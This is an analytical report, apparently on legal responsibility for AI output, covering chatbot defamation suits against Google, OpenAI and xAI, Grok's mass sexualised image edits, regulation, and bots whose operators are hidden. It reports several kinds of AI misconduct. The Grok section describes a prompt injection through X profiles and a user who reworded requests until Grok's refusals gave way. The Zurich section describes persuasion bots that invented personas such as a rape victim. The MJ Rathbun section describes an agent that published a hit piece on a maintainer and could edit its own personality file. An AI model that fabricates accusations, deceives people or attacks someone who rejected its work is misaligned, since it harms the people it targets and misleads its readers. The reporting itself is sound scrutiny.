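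| Keene v. Google | An author was serving life for murder | Part of the case survived in September 2026; amended complaint in October |
| Grybniak v. Google; Grybniak v. X | A court had found that a businessman committed fraud | Filed in 2026 |

The rulings so far are little help in predicting who will eventually win. Walters is the only plaintiff in the table to have received a full decision on the evidence. Arbitration and settlement usually leave no published reasoning. Judge Adams stressed that her decision did not require her to explore the new questions about AI. She also did not decide whether an AI's output can be defamatory, because Google had agreed to assume that it can for the purposes of its motion.

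Other claims against xAI concern images that Grok altered, which raise different legal questions from a false sentence.

### Whose words are they?

Section 230 is a 1996 US law that shields websites and their users from liability for information "provided by another information content provider". If someone posts a libel on X, the victim can generally sue the person who wrote it but not X. Courts have not settled whether the law also covers a sentence written by a chatbot.

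The argument for protection is that a chatbot adds very little of its own. It predicts words from text that others wrote, often after searching the web, to answer a user's question. When Grok repeats a false rumour from posts on X, the people who wrote those posts are arguably the source. A search engine that displays the same rumour in an extract would normally have protection, and it may seem odd for a company to lose that protection because its software rephrased the extract. Defenders can add that companies facing liability for every summary might stop summarising anything about living people, including true and important information.

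Eugene Volokh, a law professor, argues in the Hoover Institution's *Can AI Libel You?* (2026) that Section 230 offers no protection for AI-generated content. The statute's wording favours his position, because a company that supplies the false statement itself is not passing on information from another provider. Two White & Case lawyers write in Bloomberg Government's *Courts Navigating AI Defamation Opens Legal Risks for Companies* (2025) that courts are distinguishing between hosting content and contributing materially to its creation. In *Bouck*, a case against a social media platform, a court let claims proceed on the theory that the platform's generative AI tools can make it a creator of unlawful content. Katten's *Kattison Avenue Newsletter* (2026) cautions that the ruling took the plaintiffs' allegations as true and does not bind other courts.

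The stronger argument seems to be that Section 230 does not cover details a bot invents. The law was designed to direct victims to the person who wrote the falsehood, and no one outside the company wrote an invented detail. The answer is less clear when a bot accurately repeats one identifiable post and says where it came from. In many of Grok's replies, such as those that combined a rumour on X with an invented date, a court would have to separate what the bot repeated from what it invented.

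Google's first motion to dismiss Starbuck's Delaware suit relied on arguments about publication, actual malice and damages, not on Section 230. Its lawyers may have had little confidence in the Section 230 defence, or they may have been saving it for later. None of the libel rulings in the table decides whether Section 230 protects a chatbot's own words.

The answer also affects the platform and the people who share a reply. X only hosts what @AskPerplexity posts, so it has a good claim to protection whether or not Perplexity is protected. X would find it harder to claim protection for Grok's replies, because a court might doubt that a bot under the same ownership is "another" provider.

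Quinn Emanuel warns that anyone who republishes an AI's falsehood may face a libel claim. But Section 230 protects users as well as websites, so a person who merely reposts Grok's reply can argue that xAI provided the information. This defence is stronger the more clearly the words are xAI's. It does not cover anything the person adds, such as an accusation that a television network is lying.

### Whether a disclaimer is enough

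Companies have relied on warnings more than on any other defence. In January 2026, Google told the court in Keene's case that the disclaimers attached to its overviews meant ordinary users would not believe they conveyed facts (Mealey's, *Google*, 2026). The strongest form of this argument is that readers understand a sentence differently in a novel, a satire or a newspaper, and a clear warning next to an answer can similarly make it more like a suggestion to investigate than an assertion. Companies that warn users honestly should arguably be better off than those that don't. The warnings helped OpenAI in Walters's case by showing that Riehl had no reason to trust the answer and that the company had tried to prevent people from being misled.

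But the judge also relied on the warnings in the conversation itself and on what Riehl knew. She did not hold that a line in the terms of use is always enough. In Starbuck's case, Judge Adams declined to consider Google's disclaimers because she had no evidence of their wording, how prominent they were or who had seen them. Bot Mutiny's *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google* (2026) reports that the court in Keene's case treated even the presence of a disclaimer as a disputed fact.

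The Munich court went further and rejected Google's argument that users knew they had to check AI summaries and could do so by following the links. The judges said that a speaker remains responsible for a false statement even if the audience could discover the truth elsewhere. They compared the summary to a newspaper's front page, which has to be accurate for people who read no further. They added that a summary would not be very useful if everyone had to verify it link by link.

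xAI has the same problem in a more acute form, because Musk has promoted Grok for fact-checking while X's warning sits on a help page. A warning in the text of each reply would strengthen xAI's defence considerably.

Even a warning shown with the reply would not help its subject very much. An employer who reads that an applicant may have committed fraud, with a note that the bot can make mistakes, may still hire someone else. None of these rulings decides whether a warning protects a company against a claim when readers never saw it, or saw it and believed the statement anyway.

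### Notice and the duty to correct

Once the person concerned has complained, the company can no longer claim ignorance. When Starbuck filed his suit, Volokh wrote in The Volokh Conspiracy (2025) that continuing to publish the statements after Google's executives and lawyers knew they were false might amount to actual malice by the company, whatever one thinks about the mind of an AI. The White & Case lawyers expect courts to treat inaction after notice as evidence of recklessness.

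This is probably the most promising route for public figures, who otherwise have to prove what a company knew about a statement that none of its employees had read. Starbuck says he began alerting Google in December 2023 by tagging the company and its chief executive on X. An employee tried to help him and later wrote that she had failed and had resigned. His lawyers' letters reached Google's legal department on 31 July and 12 August 2025, and all 22 statements he is suing over came after that.

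Judge Adams, who had not seen the letters, found it possible that they identified those statements and reached the people responsible, who then did nothing. Starbuck will eventually need clear and convincing evidence that particular people at Google, not just the company in general, knew the statements were false or recklessly ignored the truth.

Starbuck also alleges that Google's AI admitted to a deliberate bias against him. The judge called this theory "sensational" but did not exclude it before the parties had exchanged evidence. *Defamation by AI Hallucination* (Calvert, 2026) examines the same theory. It will probably prove much weaker than the letters, because a chatbot that invents crimes can also invent an admission of bias. Google also says that Starbuck deliberately misused its tools to produce false statements, according to *Google asks court to dismiss conservative influencer’s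 AI defamation lawsuit* (Brittain, 2025).

James Keene's case shows why notice may not settle the matter. Keene, a former FBI operative whose story became a television series, says he complained to Google several times from May 2025, after its overviews claimed that he was serving a life sentence for murdering three women. Google allegedly apologised privately for an unknown error by its AI. His amended complaint lists further statements up to late September 2026. One repeated the claim about the life sentence, but others called him a "drug/gun dealer" and a "kingpin".

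If Google knew in 2025 that the claim about a life sentence was false, it has little excuse for repeating it in June 2026. It is less clear that Google learned anything about guns from Keene's complaints. A company that received a complaint about one false statement could reasonably say that it did not know about the next one. The counterargument is that repeated errors about the same person are a warning, and the company could stop its AI from answering questions about him until it had found the cause.

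There are good arguments against a strict duty to correct after every complaint. Companies would receive complaints about true statements as well as false ones, and the easiest response would be to delete everything. Someone in Grybniak's position might complain about the finding of fraud and get the SEC's accusation removed too, though the public has an interest in knowing about it. Preventing a model from ever repeating a claim is also much harder than removing one post. American courts generally assess fault at the time of publication, so a later complaint does not show what the company knew when its bot wrote the statement.

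The Munich court was willing to consider a duty that begins only with notice, but did not have to decide the question because the publishers had complained by email and through Google's online form. Google first told them that it could not process complaints sent to that email address, and three weeks later it asked for more information. The court saw no reason to limit the duty to obvious violations, because Google could compare its own summary with the linked pages without contacting anyone. This is a sensible test for bots too. xAI could check a complaint about Campact's funding against the sources Grok gave. If those sources did not support the claim, xAI could remove it without investigating Campact's accounts.

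The duty to take down a particular public reply should be easier to accept, because the complaint can link to the reply and the operator can read it and decide. Stopping Grok from making the same claim in other threads is harder, but it may matter more under American law. If xAI leaves an old reply online after a complaint, it can argue that it published the reply before it knew the claim was false. But if Grok posts the falsehood again the next day, that is a new publication by a company that has already received the evidence. None of the American rulings in the table decides how much a company must do to prevent this, or how closely the second statement must resemble the first.

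They also leave open what counts as notice when the speaker is a bot. People who object to one of Grok's replies usually do so in the thread, where Grok may answer but no employee may read the exchange. Caron, the French politician, told Grok that it had misidentified the girl in his photograph and supplied proof. xAI could argue that telling Grok did not notify the company. That argument would be awkward because Grok apologises on xAI's behalf, but American plaintiffs have to show that responsible people knew of the error. Anyone Grok has falsely accused would do better to write to xAI as well, with a link, a saved copy of the reply and the evidence that it is wrong.

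## Edited images of real people: xAI, users and regulators

In late December 2025 and early January 2026, X users asked Grok to edit photographs to make women, men and children appear undressed or in sexual poses, and Grok posted the results in the same threads. A libel claim depends on a false statement, but these images humiliated people whether or not anyone believed they were real.

### From 29 December to 14 January

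xAI switched on a one-click image-editing feature on 29 December, according to Deepfake Watch's *Blame the User, Not the Bot*. The company had offered a "Spicy Mode" for explicit images and videos since August, as Tech Brew's *xAI sues a man for misusing Grok* (2026) notes. Now anyone could upload a photograph of a real person and ask Grok to change it. Musk joined in by reposting edited pictures of Bill Gates and himself in bikinis.

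Within days, people found altered versions of their own photographs on X. KQED's *Elon Musk’s AI Company Asks San José to Halt Lawsuit* describes three of them, who are suing xAI under pseudonyms. One woman posted a photograph of herself fully clothed on 2 January and found an altered version the next day. Another plaintiff says Grok published at least six altered images in two days, and a man found two altered versions of a picture he had posted of himself shirtless. All three reported the images to X. DW reported that Sweden's deputy prime minister, Ebba Busch, said in a video on X that Grok had digitally undressed her too.

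Ofcom, the British communications regulator, contacted X on 5 January. Three or four days later, xAI limited the feature to paying users, and on 14 January it added technical barriers. Particle's *Estimate Puts Grok’s Sexualized Outputs at 3 Million in 11 Days* lists among these barriers a ban on edits that put real people in revealing clothes and a block on the feature in places where such images are illegal. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* says the separate Grok app reportedly continued to undress people in photographs.

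Charging for the feature was a poor first step. It reduced the number of people who could make such requests and gave xAI payment records for the rest, but it did not stop a paying user. xAI took 16 days to ban the edits themselves, which dealt with the problem directly. It could have switched off image editing within a day, as it had done with the whole public bot in July 2025, and then built a filter. People who used the feature harmlessly would, however, have lost it for a while.

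### Counting the images

The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a British non-profit, randomly sampled 20,000 images Grok had made. With the help of AI, it classified 12,995 of them as sexualised and applied that share to all the images from the period, according to a table in The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*. The New York Times made a separate estimate in *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (2026).

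| | The New York Times | CCDH |
|---|---|---|
| Period | Nine days | Eleven days, to 9 January |
| Images by Grok | More than 4.4 million | 4.6 million |
| Counted as sexualised | Images of women | Images of women, men and children |
| Share | At least 41% | 65% |
| Estimated total | 1.8 million | 3.0 million |

The two totals probably differ because of what each organisation counted, rather than because of sampling error. The New York Times counted only women and described its estimate as conservative. With a sample of 20,000, the sampling error in the CCDH's 65% would be less than one percentage point.

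The CCDH also estimated that about 23,000 of the sexualised images showed children. This number is less certain because it rests on only about 100 images in the sample. Chance alone could put the true figure anywhere between roughly 18,000 and 28,000, and people's ages had to be judged from their appearance. Even the lower figure would be appalling for eleven days. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) refers to "at least" 23,000 images of child sexual abuse, which treats the middle of the range as a minimum and a judgement about appearance as a legal classification.

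The number of victims may be smaller than the CCDH's total of three million images, because one person could appear in many images and the CCDH did not assess whether the people shown had consented. The total may include pictures like the one of Musk in a bikini, which he shared willingly.

Grok posted almost half a million images a day, by The New York Times' count. People could not have checked that many before Grok posted them, so xAI needed either an automatic filter that worked or a much more limited feature.

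### Under the victim's own post

People could make fake nude pictures long before Grok, but they normally had to find the software, make the picture and find somewhere to publish it. On X, a single request to Grok did all of this. The victim's own post often supplied the photograph, and Grok's version appeared beneath it, where the victim's friends, colleagues and followers were most likely to see it. Ashley St. Clair, a conservative influencer who has a child with Musk, told Fortune (2026) that users had worked from the pictures on her X profile.

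The requests were also public, so anyone reading a thread could see what had worked and try it on someone else. Each picture that stayed online suggested that the person who asked for it had got away with it. Nobody has measured how many of the images came from people copying earlier requests, because both estimates only count images.

Some people seem to have used the images as punishment. The Associated Press (2026) reported that Jess Asato, a British Labour MP, said someone used Grok to make fake pictures of her in a bikini after she criticised deepfake pornography. When such a picture appears in a public argument, other people also see what may happen to them if they speak up.

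The person in an edited picture had little control over it. Deleting the original photograph would not have removed Grok's version, and reporting that version meant waiting for X to act. St. Clair says xAI failed to take down images despite her public and private requests to remove them, according to Bloomberg Law's *Ashley St. Clair Sues Elon Musk’s xAI Over Grok Sexual Images* (2026).

Victims could at least find out about edited images that were posted publicly. A fourth plaintiff in the case that KQED describes alleges that her father used Grok to sexualise pictures of her as a minor. Those images never appeared on X, and she heard of his arrest only on 26 February.

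### xAI's case against the user

In January, Musk argued that Grok acts only on users' requests and refuses illegal ones. He wrote that the company would fix the bug if "adversarial hacking" produced something unexpected, and that anyone who used Grok to make illegal content would face "the same consequences as if they upload illegal content".

Users who request these images clearly bear some of the responsibility, because they choose the victim and usually know that the victim has not agreed. Under British law, creating or requesting an intimate image of an adult without consent has been a crime since 6 February 2026 (Ofcom, 2026), and sharing one was already a crime.

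On 14 July, xAI sued a user, Terry Harwood, in a federal court in Texas. Police in South Carolina had arrested Harwood, 67, in February on charges of sexually exploiting minors. In its complaint, xAI alleges that he opened accounts under false names and turned ordinary photographs into sexually explicit images. It describes Grok as a "neutral tool, subject to user control" that refused his requests until he found ways round its safeguards. xAI wants damages, a permanent ban on his use of the service, and an order making him cover its losses if his alleged victims sue the company. Harwood had not publicly responded when The Next Web published *xAI’s first lawsuit against a user tests who is responsible*.

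Unlike most users in the threads, Harwood allegedly hid his identity and kept rewording his request after a series of refusals. Someone who does that deserves much of the blame for the images he eventually gets. In the threads, users made requests in public, and Grok posted millions of images in response. When Grok complied at the first attempt, there was no working safeguard for the user to defeat.

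Even Harwood is not accused of breaking into anything. By xAI's own account, Harwood kept asking until something worked, which a company that offers an image generator to the public has to expect. Tech Brew compares the case with one that Microsoft brought in 2024 against a group it said had stolen access keys to its image generator.

The demand that Harwood cover xAI's losses would matter most if a court first held xAI liable to his victims, so it is hard to reconcile with the idea that the user alone is responsible. Courts often find two parties responsible for the same harm and divide the cost between them.

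xAI also gave figures for its own enforcement in 2026: 52,222 suspended accounts, 73,604 reports to the American clearing house for child abuse material, and at least 244 arrests. The number of reports does not reveal how many images Grok made, because a report can also follow a request that it refused. An amended complaint filed against xAI on 7 July challenges the quality of the reports. It alleges that a plaintiff's stepfather used Grok to make thousands of abuse images from one photograph of her, and that xAI sent a single report containing only the original, innocent photograph.

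### The case against the product

St. Clair and the California plaintiffs rely partly on product liability, the law that makes manufacturers pay for injuries caused by defective goods. St. Clair calls Grok "unreasonably dangerous as designed". The California suit alleges design and manufacturing defects, and negligence in omitting standard safety measures, according to ABA Journal's *Should AI companies be held liable for deepfakes?*.

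A design defect is a fault in a product's plan, so every copy has it. In many American states, the plaintiff must show that a safer design was feasible, and xAI's restrictions of 14 January suggest that one was. American courts generally do not let plaintiffs use a later repair to prove that the original product was defective, because that might discourage companies from making repairs. But courts may allow the repair as evidence that a safer design was feasible if the company disputes this. A manufacturing defect means that one copy differs from the plan, which seems a poor description of a model that behaved the same way for thousands of people.

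This approach helps a victim because she does not have to prove that anyone believed the picture. She can also argue that her claim concerns the design of a machine rather than the publication of other people's content, which matters because of Section 230. But courts developed these rules for cars and power tools, and they may decide that a chatbot is a service. xAI can also compare itself to a photo-editing software company, which does not normally pay damages when a customer uses its product to make a fake nude.

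The comparison with photo-editing software is weaker for public replies than for the private app. A company that sells such software does not post customers' work under its own name and usually does not know what they are making. Grok's pictures appeared on xAI's own account, where everyone at the company could see them. Vergnolle writes that internal documents suggest Grok's safety team had only two or three people for most of 2025. This would help a plaintiff argue that the company took too little care before launching the feature.

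Asato's claim, filed in the High Court in London on 3 June 2026, does not depend on proving a defect. It is for misuse of private information and breach of data protection law, neither of which requires her to show that the picture deceived anyone. However, Slaughter and May's *Who answers for AI* (2026) notes that English courts have not yet applied these rules to the output of generative AI.

Her best evidence may be an instruction that she says told the model it had "no restrictions on adult sexual content or offensive content". xAI, not its users, wrote the model's instructions. But the same instructions allegedly told the model to refuse help with crimes, so xAI can argue that it never authorised illegal images.

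In July, Asato asked for an order requiring "effective and permanent technical measures" to stop Grok from making manipulated images of her, according to The Next Web's *UK MP asks High Court to force xAI to stop Grok*. xAI had not yet filed a defence, and there was no hearing date. A filter for Asato alone would have to recognise her face, so xAI would need to process more of her personal data. A ban on sexualised edits of any real person would protect her without that extra processing.

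### What X's terms can settle

The American suits have so far mostly been about which court should hear them. X's terms have directed users to courts in northern Texas since November 2024. St. Clair sued in New York on 15 January 2026, and xAI responded by suing her in Texas, alleging that she had broken the terms by suing elsewhere. She called this "jurisdictional bullying", according to Law360's *X.AI LLC et al v. St Clair* (2026).

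A New York judge denied her an immediate injunction in January. Mealey's *Federal Judge Won’t Stay Transfer Of Case Targeting Grok’s Sexual Images* (2026) reports that in July a judge there refused to delay moving a suit that appears to be hers to Texas. The following month, xAI was still arguing that its own suit against her should proceed, according to Law360's *X.AI Says Suit Against Mother Of Musk's Child Should Go On*.

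The California plaintiffs have done better. xAI argued that the three X users among them had clicked "Got it" on notices about the terms and kept using their accounts. The plaintiffs' lawyers replied that xAI had not produced images of either sign-up screen, and that one plaintiff had joined in 2009 under terms that did not bind him to later versions. The judge refused on 28 September to pause the case or move it to Texas, Law360's *Grok-Maker Can't Get Deepfake Suit Paused Or Transferred* reports. In an unrelated privacy suit, another California judge had found that xAI's own terms were too inconspicuous to bind a user, according to PPC Land's *xAI loses Texas venue bid*.

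xAI wants to hold these victims to the terms because they had X accounts, even though they had not asked Grok for anything. Strangers also got their photographs through those accounts. xAI's position may be sound contract law, but it leaves the victims who are most exposed to the public bot with less choice of court than other victims.

The terms apply more naturally to the people who request the images. xAI accuses Harwood of violating them, and a clause that makes users responsible for outputs would help the company recover money from the person who made the request. That clause could not by itself defeat a claim by someone who never agreed to it, such as the fourth California plaintiff, who is apparently not an X user. An agreement about which court hears a case also doesn't determine who made the picture.

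### The European Union

The European Commission opened an investigation of X under the Digital Services Act on 26 January 2026. It is examining whether X assessed and reduced the risks of adding Grok's functions to its platform, and whether X should have submitted a special risk report before doing so (European Commission, *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act*, 2026). The case was still undecided in early December.

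The Act protects companies that host other people's content, but the Munich court refused to apply that protection to text that Google's AI had composed. The Act also requires very large platforms to assess and reduce the risks their services create. Under that requirement, it hardly matters whether Grok or the user made a picture, because the platform has to deal with the risk either way.

X has published three annual risk reports, and Vergnolle found that X did not assess Grok in any of them. She argues that Grok is either part of X's service or a related system, so X had to include it. Her argument is persuasive for a bot that answers in X's threads but less clear for the separate app. In one report, X did consider child abuse material in general and rated its spread a "low risk item".

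False text can fall within these duties too. The Act's list of systemic risks includes harm to public debate, elections and public security, so a bot that repeatedly misidentifies war footage could be a risk even though each reply is legal. But because the duties concern the system as a whole, the Commission could require X to make such errors less likely without getting a correction for a photographer whom Grok wrongly contradicted. Vergnolle fears that if the Commission cannot act firmly on child abuse images, which are the most clearly illegal, it will achieve even less on disinformation.

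The EU has also banned AI tools that digitally undress people, partly in response to Grok. The ban applies from December 2026. Vergnolle asks whether the EU needed a new rule or only better enforcement of existing ones.

### The United Kingdom

Most duties in the UK's *Online Safety Act 2023* concern user-generated content, meaning content that a user generates or shares on a service and that other users may encounter there. A bot counts as a user if it interacts with such content and the service's provider does not control it. @AskPerplexity counts as a user on X because another company controls it. Grok may not, since xAI and X have the same owner and xAI arguably runs the bot on X's behalf.

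On its own, that rule would give X duties about Perplexity's bot but none about Grok. The Act avoids this by also counting content that a user generates with "an automated tool applied by the user", so an altered picture that someone requests from Grok counts as that person's content. Musk also places responsibility on the user, but under the Act, classifying the picture this way gives X a duty to reduce the risk of such pictures and remove them quickly. A post that Grok published without anyone asking would be harder to fit into the definition.

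Under the Act, it also matters whether a chatbot is used publicly or privately. Ofcom's *AI chatbots and online regulation* (2025) says that AI content shared by users is regulated in the same way as content written by a human. CREATe, a research centre at the University of Glasgow, doubts that the Act's definition of user-generated content covers pictures or text that stay in one user's chat with a bot, since no other user can encounter them there. In February 2026, Ofcom decided that it could not investigate the creation of illegal images by the standalone Grok service, but that it could investigate X because the images were posted there.

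Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026), which it opened on 12 January, is still under way. In February and March, its researchers tested X and Grok from accounts that Ofcom managed, according to Digital Policy Alert (2026). On 14 October, after X fixed a problem with age checks, Ofcom paused its assessment of the duties to protect children from pornography and concentrated on illegal content. It promised another update before the end of the year. Ofcom can fine X up to £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater, but must first issue provisional findings and let the company respond.

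Parliament has since gone further with the Crime and Policing Act, which from 29 June 2026 makes it a crime to make or supply a tool for generating fake intimate images, punishable by up to three years in prison. The offence can apply to companies and their officers, even abroad. Courts will have to decide whether a general chatbot that users can get to produce such images is a tool "for use" in making them.

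The Online Safety Act is much less useful against false text. The Act defines illegal content as content that amounts to a criminal offence, and libel is not a crime in England. Sending a false message is an offence only if the sender knows it is false and intends to cause harm. A person who sincerely asks Grok about a video from Minab does not know that the answer is wrong, and it is doubtful that a chatbot can know or intend anything in the legal sense. Taylor Wessing's *The applicability of the Online Safety Act to generative AI* notes that the Act allows a bot's output to amount to an offence but does not settle whose state of mind counts.

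Data protection law may apply more broadly, because it requires personal data to be accurate. The UK's data protection regulator is investigating X and xAI, but its inquiry concerns the manipulated images.

### India

In January 2026, India's technology ministry warned X that it could lose its legal immunity over the images. Section 79 of the Information Technology Act protects an online service from liability for other people's content if the service takes due care and does not select or modify what it transmits.

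It is doubtful whether that protection covered Grok's pictures, since Grok had modified the photographs itself. The threat therefore mainly concerned other content on X. A platform without immunity could be liable for its users' unlawful posts as well as its own bot's. That risk gives it a strong reason to comply, and also a reason to delete lawful posts that a government dislikes.

Losing immunity in India, unlike the British duties, could affect X's liability for false text. It would create no new offence, but defamation is both a civil wrong and a crime there, and X would have one fewer defence when someone complained about a false accusation.

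### When the asker provokes the answer

In August 2026, X users got Grok to post an accusation that Musk had viewed child sexual abuse material, and a call for his killing. There was no evidence for the accusation. InternetUA, summarising a report by Futurism, says the users put the claims in their own profiles and led the bot to repeat them. A later Grok post attributed this to "prompt injection", in which someone hides instructions or claims in material that a model reads. That explanation is consistent with Futurism's report.

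These users bear far more responsibility than someone who asks whether a video is real. They composed the accusation, knew they had no evidence for it and used Grok to give it a wider audience or more authority. Musk's rule that they should face the same consequences as if they had posted it themselves seems fair here. Applying the rule to the user who asked Grok when and where the London police had filmed their video would make no sense, because nothing in that question suggested the false answer.

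Most provoked answers will be harder to classify. Someone may ask a leading question out of honest suspicion, or ask for an insult without choosing the words. It would be reasonable to consider how much of the harmful statement came from the asker and whether the asker expected it to be false. A request to undress a stranger is close to the August case because the humiliating idea came from the asker, even if the asker did not make the picture.

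xAI still has some responsibility when users provoke its bot. Prompt injection is a well-known weakness, and a developer can reduce it by having the model treat text in a profile as an unverified claim. The company also decides whether a provoked answer appears in public. In August, other readers saw the accusation under Grok's name, and the text that produced it was in a profile they had no reason to open.

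An ordinary person in Musk's position would want the reply removed and a correction shown to those who had read it, whether xAI's model or a malicious asker was mainly to blame. Provocation is a good reason for xAI to recover its costs from the asker, or for a court to make the asker pay most of the damages, but it doesn't justify leaving the accusation online.

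## Bots whose operator is hidden

Readers of a public reply from Grok know that a chatbot wrote it and can easily find out that xAI runs the account. In one case on the discussion site Reddit, people did not know they were arguing with a bot. In another case on GitHub, where programmers share and discuss software, people knew they were arguing with a bot but could not find out who ran it.

### A secret experiment on Reddit

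Members of the Reddit forum r/changemyview post opinions they are willing to reconsider, and others argue against them. The poster awards a "delta" to any comment that changes their mind, which gives researchers a ready-made measure of persuasion. The forum had 3.8 million users in April 2025 (Ho, 2025).

A team at the University of Zurich spent four months posting AI-generated comments on Reddit's r/changemyview (CMV) forum without telling anyone. Willison (2025), in *Unauthorized Experiment on CMV Involving AI-generated Comments*, says the project ran from November 2024 to March 2025. PC Gamer's *Outraged Redditors discover they have been subject to a secret chatbot experiment* reports more than 1,700 comments. The researchers said they had created 13 accounts, according to heise online's *Unwanted AI experiment on Reddit*, while Willison writes of dozens.

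Some of the accounts had invented life stories. Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) lists a rape victim, a trauma counsellor specialising in abuse, and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing Formal Legal Demands Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment* describes how the researchers also used a separate AI to read the earlier posts of the people the bots were answering and guess their age, race, gender, location and political beliefs, so that the bots could argue more effectively.

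The researchers claimed that the AI comments were three to six times more persuasive than human ones, but this is weak evidence that the bots argued better. A comment from a supposed survivor may persuade people because of the experience it describes. A bot that is allowed to invent experiences to suit each argument has an advantage over honest humans that has little to do with reasoning. To measure that advantage separately, the researchers would have needed to compare bots that invented a past with bots that did not.

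As a planned step in the study, the researchers told the moderators about it and asked them to keep the researchers' names secret. On 26 April 2025, the moderators told the forum in a post that listed the bot accounts, and Reddit suspended those accounts. Members who saw the post and remembered the username could now check whether they had argued with a bot.

The moderators also complained to the university and asked it to block publication. Its ethics commission formally warned the principal investigator but replied that it had no power over publication. It added that suppressing the study would be disproportionate because the insights were important and the risks minimal. Reddit called the experiment "improper and highly unethical" and announced formal legal demands against the researchers. By 30 April the researchers had closed public access to their draft, though Retraction Watch had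 kept a copy. The university later said the researchers had decided not to publish the results.

### The case for deceiving people

The researchers argued that they could not have done the study openly. They had a point, because people may judge a text differently when they know who wrote it, as they did when Renault and colleagues named Grok as the author of a fact-check. The Zurich team also said they had read every comment before posting it to make sure it was harmless. They apologised for breaking the forum's rule against AI comments but thought the subject important enough to justify doing so. Propagandists who use bots to persuade people will not ask for consent either, so the public has an interest in knowing how well such bots work.

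Casey Fiesler, an information scientist at the University of Colorado, called the experiment "one of the worst violations of research ethics I've ever seen". The researchers explained why they hid that an AI was writing, but not why it needed to claim to be a rape victim, since a bot can argue about almost anything without inventing a personal history. The manual review makes this harder to excuse, because someone read those claims, knew they were false and approved them.

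The researchers also had less deceptive ways to study persuasion. OpenAI had tested its models on a downloaded copy of the forum's posts, without involving any members. That method cannot show whether someone in a live argument changes their mind, but the moderators told Retraction Watch that they were happy to help researchers who approached them beforehand. The chance that the moderators might have refused this particular study was a poor reason not to ask them.

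The university seems to have considered only harm to individuals, such as trauma, when it claimed that the risks were minimal. Sarah Gilbert, who directs research at Cornell University's Citizens and Technology Lab, was concerned about the forum as a whole. The forum works only if members believe they are arguing with real people. Volunteers had spent years building that trust, and the researchers damaged it without asking anyone.

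### The attack on Scott Shambaugh

Scott Shambaugh is a volunteer maintainer of Matplotlib, a free charting library for the Python programming language. People download it about 130 million times a month. Maintainers decide which changes from strangers go into the software. Matplotlib's rules require a human who understands the code to take part in every contribution.

In February 2026, an AI agent called MJ Rathbun proposed a small change to make the library faster. The agent ran on OpenClaw, free software that lets people run AI agents on their own computers. The user describes the agent's personality in a text file named SOUL.md and can then leave it to act online by itself. Shambaugh rejected the proposal, partly because he had set the task aside for beginners. He had spent longer describing the task than it would have taken him to do it.

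Willison (2026), in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, recounts that the agent answered in the GitHub thread with a link to a blog post it had written about Shambaugh. Shambaugh quotes the post at length in his own piece of the same title. The post accused him of prejudice and insecurity and of protecting "his little fiefdom". The agent had searched the internet for information about him and mixed what it found with invented details. It later apologised in the thread and in another blog post, but the attack stayed online.

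Shambaugh's rough impression was that about a quarter of the comments he saw took the agent's side. He noticed that this usually happened where people had followed a link straight to the agent's blog. As with screenshots of Grok's answers, those readers saw the accusation without the discussion that would have explained it.

### Looking for the operator

MJ Rathbun was openly an AI, but nobody knew who had set it up. After Shambaugh asked for help, a reader named Robert Lehmann showed him how to extract the account's activity from GitHub. The record, which Shambaugh published, shows the agent working at regular intervals, day and night, for 59 hours, and posting the attack eight hours in. A person would have slept, so this is good evidence that software was running the account. But a human could still have ordered the attack with a single message, and the record doesn't identify who that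 would be.

The operator came forward anonymously six days after the attack. In a statement that Shambaugh reproduces, they called the agent "a social experiment" to see whether it could contribute to scientific software. They had switched between models from several companies, so no company could see everything the agent was doing. When the agent told them someone had commented on its work, they usually replied, "you respond, dont ask me". They denied ordering the attack or reading it before publication. After the agent reported the criticism, they told it to "act more professional".

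The agent's personality file described it as a "scientific programming God" and included instructions not to back down, to support free speech, and not to be an asshole. The operator did not know when some of these lines had appeared, because the agent could edit the file itself. Shambaugh estimates a 75% chance that the agent acted on its own, a 20% chance that the operator directed or approved the attack, and a 5% chance that a human was posing as an AI. Nobody can check these estimates without the operator's private logs.

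The answer would affect how much blame the operator deserves, but they deserve some either way. Someone who gives an agent a blog, lets it form strong opinions and tells it not to ask before responding has accepted that it will publish things no human has read. The operator also knew about the criticism and still kept the agent running for six days.

Shambaugh asked the operator to shut the agent down, and its GitHub account then became inactive. He asked GitHub not to delete the account, to preserve a public record. He had found clues to the operator's location and background but kept them to himself to avoid a witch hunt. Under the Hamburg court's approach in the Campact case, whoever runs an account can be held responsible for what it posts, but a claimant still has to know whom to sue.

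### Quotations he never gave

On 13 February, the technology news site Ars Technica published an article about the attack that contained invented quotations from Shambaugh. According to Harrison Dupré's *Ars Technica Fires Reporter After AI Controversy Involving Fabricated Quotes*, the reporter said he was ill with a fever when he tried to use an AI tool to extract quotations. When it failed, he asked ChatGPT why, and got a paraphrase that he mistook for Shambaugh's own words. Shambaugh suspects that ChatGPT never accessed the text and made up something plausible, because his blog blocks AI programs.

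Ars Technica took the article down. Two days after publishing it, the site admitted in an *Editor's Note* (2026) that an AI tool had fabricated the quotations and called this "a serious failure of our standards". The reporter publicly took full responsibility and had lost his job by the end of the month.

Shambaugh was only partly satisfied. He wanted Ars Technica to restore the article and identify the false quotations, because removing the whole article had also withdrawn the accurate parts, and some readers had concluded that the story about the agent was itself untrue. But he also describes the episode as an example of accountability working. Readers knew the publication, the editor and the reporter, and left more than 1,300 comments under the site's statement. Nobody could put that kind of pressure on the person behind MJ Rathbun.

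### What a labelled company bot provides

To hold someone accountable for a bot's post, people need to know that a bot wrote it, who operates the bot, and where to send a complaint that a human will read. An account such as @grok provides most of this information from the start.

| | The Reddit accounts | MJ Rathbun | @grok |
|---|---|---|---|
| Could readers tell that an AI was writing? | No | Yes | Yes |
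| Could they find the operator? | Only after the study, and then the university rather than the individuals | No; the operator came forward without a name | Yes, xAI |
| Where could they complain? | To the moderators and later the university | To the agent itself, or to GitHub | To xAI or X, though perhaps without a useful answer |

An "AI" label would have ended the deception on Reddit, but it would not have helped Shambaugh, who already knew he was dealing with an AI and needed someone who could take the post down. By contrast, once the Reddit moderators learned about the experiment, they could complain to a known institution with rules and authority over the researchers, though they disliked its answer.

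### Article 50 of the EU's AI Act

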